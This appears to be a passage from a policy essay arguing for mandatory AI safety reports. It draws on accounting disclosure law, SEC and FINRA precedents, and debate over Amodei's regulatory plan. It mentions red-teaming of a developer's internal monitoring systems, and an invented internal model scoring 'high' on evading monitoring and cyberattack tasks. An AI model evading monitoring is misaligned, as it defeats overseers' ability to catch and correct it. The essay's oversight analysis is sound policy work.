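A missing result is harder to interpret than a vague one, because readers can't tell whether the developer never ran the test or is hiding a bad result. If developers must declare which tests they didn't run, one with a bad result has to publish it or lie, and its own staff would know about the lie. The declaration should count an abandoned test as one that was run, or developers could stop a test as soon as the early results looked bad and declare that they hadn't run it.

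"We did not test this" could become a convenient answer. Companies disclosed segment assets less often once the accounting code let them explain the omission instead. A developer that has not run a test on the minimum list should therefore also have to give a deadline for running it.

### Secrets and dangerous details

Zhou's work on SFAS 131 suggests that some companies suffer when rivals read their figures, but the studies of redacted contracts suggest that others use secrecy to hide bad news. A sensible compromise is for companies to give the regulator everything and mark each gap in the public version with a reason and an end date. They should explain who could misuse the information, such as a rival or an attacker, and how.

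Many commercial secrets don't last long. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer could tell regulators and auditors immediately how an internal model is related to its public ones, and everyone else after a short delay. Instructions for getting past a safeguard may have to stay secret for much longer.

AI reports can also go to more than two kinds of reader. Kolt and colleagues proposed in 2024 that only governments should receive details of current and planned training runs, but that governments, other developers and independent experts should all receive information about risks and safeguards. A developer would receive other companies' information only if it contributed its own. Segment reporting has no such arrangement, because shareholders and rivals read the same reports.

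A regulator that holds every developer's secrets is an attractive target for thieves. Kolt and colleagues list information security first among the things a government recipient needs. If a state office can't protect the most dangerous details, its staff could read them at the developer's premises instead of keeping copies.

### Who checks the report?

Published review letters like the SEC's require fewer resources than any other check, and a regulator could start sending them almost immediately. But they test only the developer's explanation, and a developer may explain false or careless results very well.

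Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders can't easily verify a report without access to the models. They still think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a regulator could later use the report against them. This seems optimistic, given how small the fines under SB 53 are.

Direct access can reveal problems that an exchange of letters would miss. According to Charnock and colleagues, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Independent checks seem to be rare even in published safety research. Navaie looked at ten papers on AI alignment and found no independent verification of the central claim in any of them, although the sample is very small.

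In addition to review letters, the largest developers should therefore have both outside auditors and evaluators who work inside the company. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, so the regulator could choose the auditor and have the developer pay. An evaluator who depends on the developer's goodwill for access may soften a conclusion. A legal right of access would help, as would a rule that the developer can redact secrets but can't veto publication. Anthropic has already agreed to the second measure with METR.

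### The rules applied to an invented developer

Suppose a developer has three models. It sells Assistant to the public and Coder to companies. Only its own staff use Researcher, which helps train the next models, and the public doesn't know that Researcher exists. Coder completed 40% of a set of cyberattack tasks when it went on sale in January, and three monthly updates have since added 5 percentage points each. The developer compares each version only with the one before and treats a gain of less than 10 points as minor, so it has published nothing new about Coder.

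| Subject | What readers see now | What they would see under the seven rules |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Assistant and Coder | All three, which use 97% of the computing for running models |
| Cyberattack tasks completed ("high" from 50%) | "Acceptable" for both models | Assistant 20%; Coder 55%, up from 40% in January; Researcher "high" |
| Biological weapons tasks completed ("high" from 30%) | "Low" for both models | Assistant 15%; Coder 10%; Researcher not tested, test due by 1 September |
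| Successful attempts to evade monitoring ("high" from 20%) | Nothing | Assistant 5%; Coder 10%; Researcher "high" |
| Information withheld | No sign that anything is missing | Researcher's exact scores, for six months, because rivals could use them to plan their own research |
| Outside checks | None | An evaluator repeated a sample of the tests and got similar scores |

Everything in the middle column can be true. Coder's card was accurate in January, and the developer followed its own definition of a substantial change.

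The regulator's copy would also include Researcher's exact scores, 70% on the cyberattack tasks and 30% on evading monitoring, and the papers that the safety committee read before it let staff use the model. Suppose those papers included the 70% but left out the 30%, which the testers had recorded two days earlier. A regulator who compared the papers with the test records would notice, and could ask the developer when the committee learned of the result. The omission might be innocent, for example if the testers were still checking the result.

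A drawback of the new report is that rivals now know the developer has an unreleased model with strong hacking skills, and may guess that a launch is coming. Readers still don't know how dangerous Researcher is, because nobody has tested it on biology or measured what it could do with Coder's help.

### Objections to compulsory reports

When financial disclosure hurts a company, its rivals and customers may gain, so society as a whole may lose little. But disclosure about AI can harm society if rivals use what they learn to speed up a dangerous race. Charnock and colleagues point out that competitors might accelerate their own research if they saw a developer move much of its computing to internal use. The public report on the invented developer therefore gives a single figure of 97%, and only the regulator receives the breakdown by model. The case for withholding information about safeguards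 is weaker, because the public may benefit if rivals copy them.

Compliance costs are hard to judge because nobody has good figures. Charnock and colleagues don't estimate them, but expect most of the cost to come at the start, when a developer draws up its list of models. The FASB could argue that the segment figures it required already existed. That argument is weaker for AI, because a developer may have to run tests it has never run before, and tests of AI agents can need a lot of computing and careful preparation. To save work, a quarterly report could confirm the previous one if neither the models nor their uses had changed much.

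Reporting costs matter most for small companies. A compliance cost of $10 million a year would be 1% of a $1 billion research budget but half of a $20 million one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest applying the rules only to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. A spending threshold would also avoid some of the arguments over how to measure the computing that went into each model.

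A fuller report might also make people feel safer than they should. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* criticises SB 53 for requiring developers to describe what they do rather than prove that it works, and argues that disclosure changes behaviour only when a regulator also has standards and can enforce them. Developers would report more results under the seven rules than under SB 53, but those results would not prove that a system is safe. Navaie argues that no finite set of tests can establish that a general-purpose system is safe, because people can use it in an effectively unlimited number of ways.

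A safeguard that blocks all of 1,000 independent test attacks could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, about 3,000 of a million similar attacks would succeed. Real attackers will also try things that the testers didn't, so even 0.3% may be too low. A regulator could require developers to publish this upper limit next to every test result that shows no failures. Audited profits are also uncertain, but an auditor can check them against past sales and payments.

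Rules can also become outdated within months. Charnock and colleagues note that two of the tests they recommend may soon be uninformative because they are too easy for the best models. The law should therefore name the subjects and let the regulator choose the tests. When a new test replaces an old one, developers could report both for a year so readers can still follow the trend.

### Could the SEC do it?

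In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose that US public companies report AI incidents and risks the way they already report cybersecurity ones. Since 2023, these companies have had to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days and describe each year how they manage such risks. The AI reports would also carry machine-readable labels to make them easier to compare. Strauss and colleagues judge that the cybersecurity rule "seems to have worked" alongside strong enforcement, since companies now report incidents faster and in a more comparable form.

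They also examined 7,856 AI-related filings that companies made between November 2022 and September 2025 to announce important events. About two thirds of those they could classify were positive in tone. The filings were almost exclusively about commercial matters such as partnerships and licences, and rarely mentioned safety. This is roughly what disclosure theory would predict, since companies filed most of them under a voluntary heading.

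A separate heading for AI incidents would make bad news harder to leave out, but it would still cover only what matters to investors, so a false tip to the police might not qualify. The duty would also apply only to companies that report to the SEC. Strauss and colleagues blame a 2012 law for letting large companies avoid this reporting. The law raised the threshold for mandatory registration from 500 shareholders to 2,000, with some exceptions. They propose closing the gaps that let OpenAI and Anthropic grow so large as private companies. SEC filings would be a useful second channel, particularly once Anthropic sells shares to the public, but they could not replace a report written for the people at risk.

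### An industry body under government supervision

Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, wants the industry to write binding rules under a government agency that must approve them. The model is FINRA, the body that regulates American stockbrokers under the SEC. Every brokerage firm must join, and members' fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. Minor rule changes take effect at once, though the SEC can reverse them within 60 days, and larger changes usually take a few months. An AI body could update its tests the same way.

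Compulsory membership would also mean that no developer lost customers by being the only one to follow a costly safety rule. Because the industry would pay for it, the body could hire experts at salaries that governments can't match.

The weak point of Thomas's proposal is that AI companies would help govern the body that oversees them. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, but an AI body might have a dozen, each with a seat on the board alongside independent directors. Members could agree on reports that embarrassed none of them. Thomas replies that the agency could overrule them and that a few companies are easier to watch than thousands.

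The FASB may be a better precedent for writing the reporting rules. It is also private and works under the SEC, but it isn't run by the companies that follow its standards. When companies objected to SFAS 131, the FASB made some concessions but refused them a blanket exemption. An AI standards board could also listen to developers without giving them votes.

### Amodei's plan and Sacks's reply

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law that would go well beyond reporting. According to the summary in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), developers would have to carry out risk assessments, submit to independent audits and accept evaluators inside the company. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block a training run or a release.

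If officials can use a report to block a model, a bad score can delay a product by months, so the developer has much more reason to make the score look good. Its report would then tell readers less, as in the model of vague statements. A law that lets officials block models therefore needs outside testing far more than a law that only informs the public. Amodei's plan includes both the power to block and outside testing, and Congress shouldn't adopt that power without the testing.

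David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture". He objects that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that the system wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Amodei's company, Anthropic, would clearly gain if smaller rivals couldn't afford to comply with the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race when Amodei called for slowing it down.

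In October, Sacks criticised a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. A $1 billion spending threshold would meet most of that objection. Developers might try to stay under it by spreading the spending across subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan note that other areas of law already have ways to treat linked companies as one.

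A high threshold leaves a different gap because it exempts smaller models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about these models, especially ones that anyone can download and modify. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this problem, and quarterly reports from a few large companies wouldn't solve it either.

Sacks prefers product liability. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Europe's strict liability rules start on 9 December. Liability gives developers a reason to prevent harm without a regulator having to choose the tests. But Thomas argues that developers will discount the largest disasters because they couldn't pay for them anyway. Liability also works better when victims can find out what the developer knew, so disclosure and liability fit together fairly well.

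Congress may now be more willing to act. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will take control of both houses in January, though the White House may still resist. Some of the seven rules might not need Congress. New York's new office can define what it means for a developer to describe its safety practices "in detail", and might use that power to require fixed scales and a list of the tests that nobody ran.
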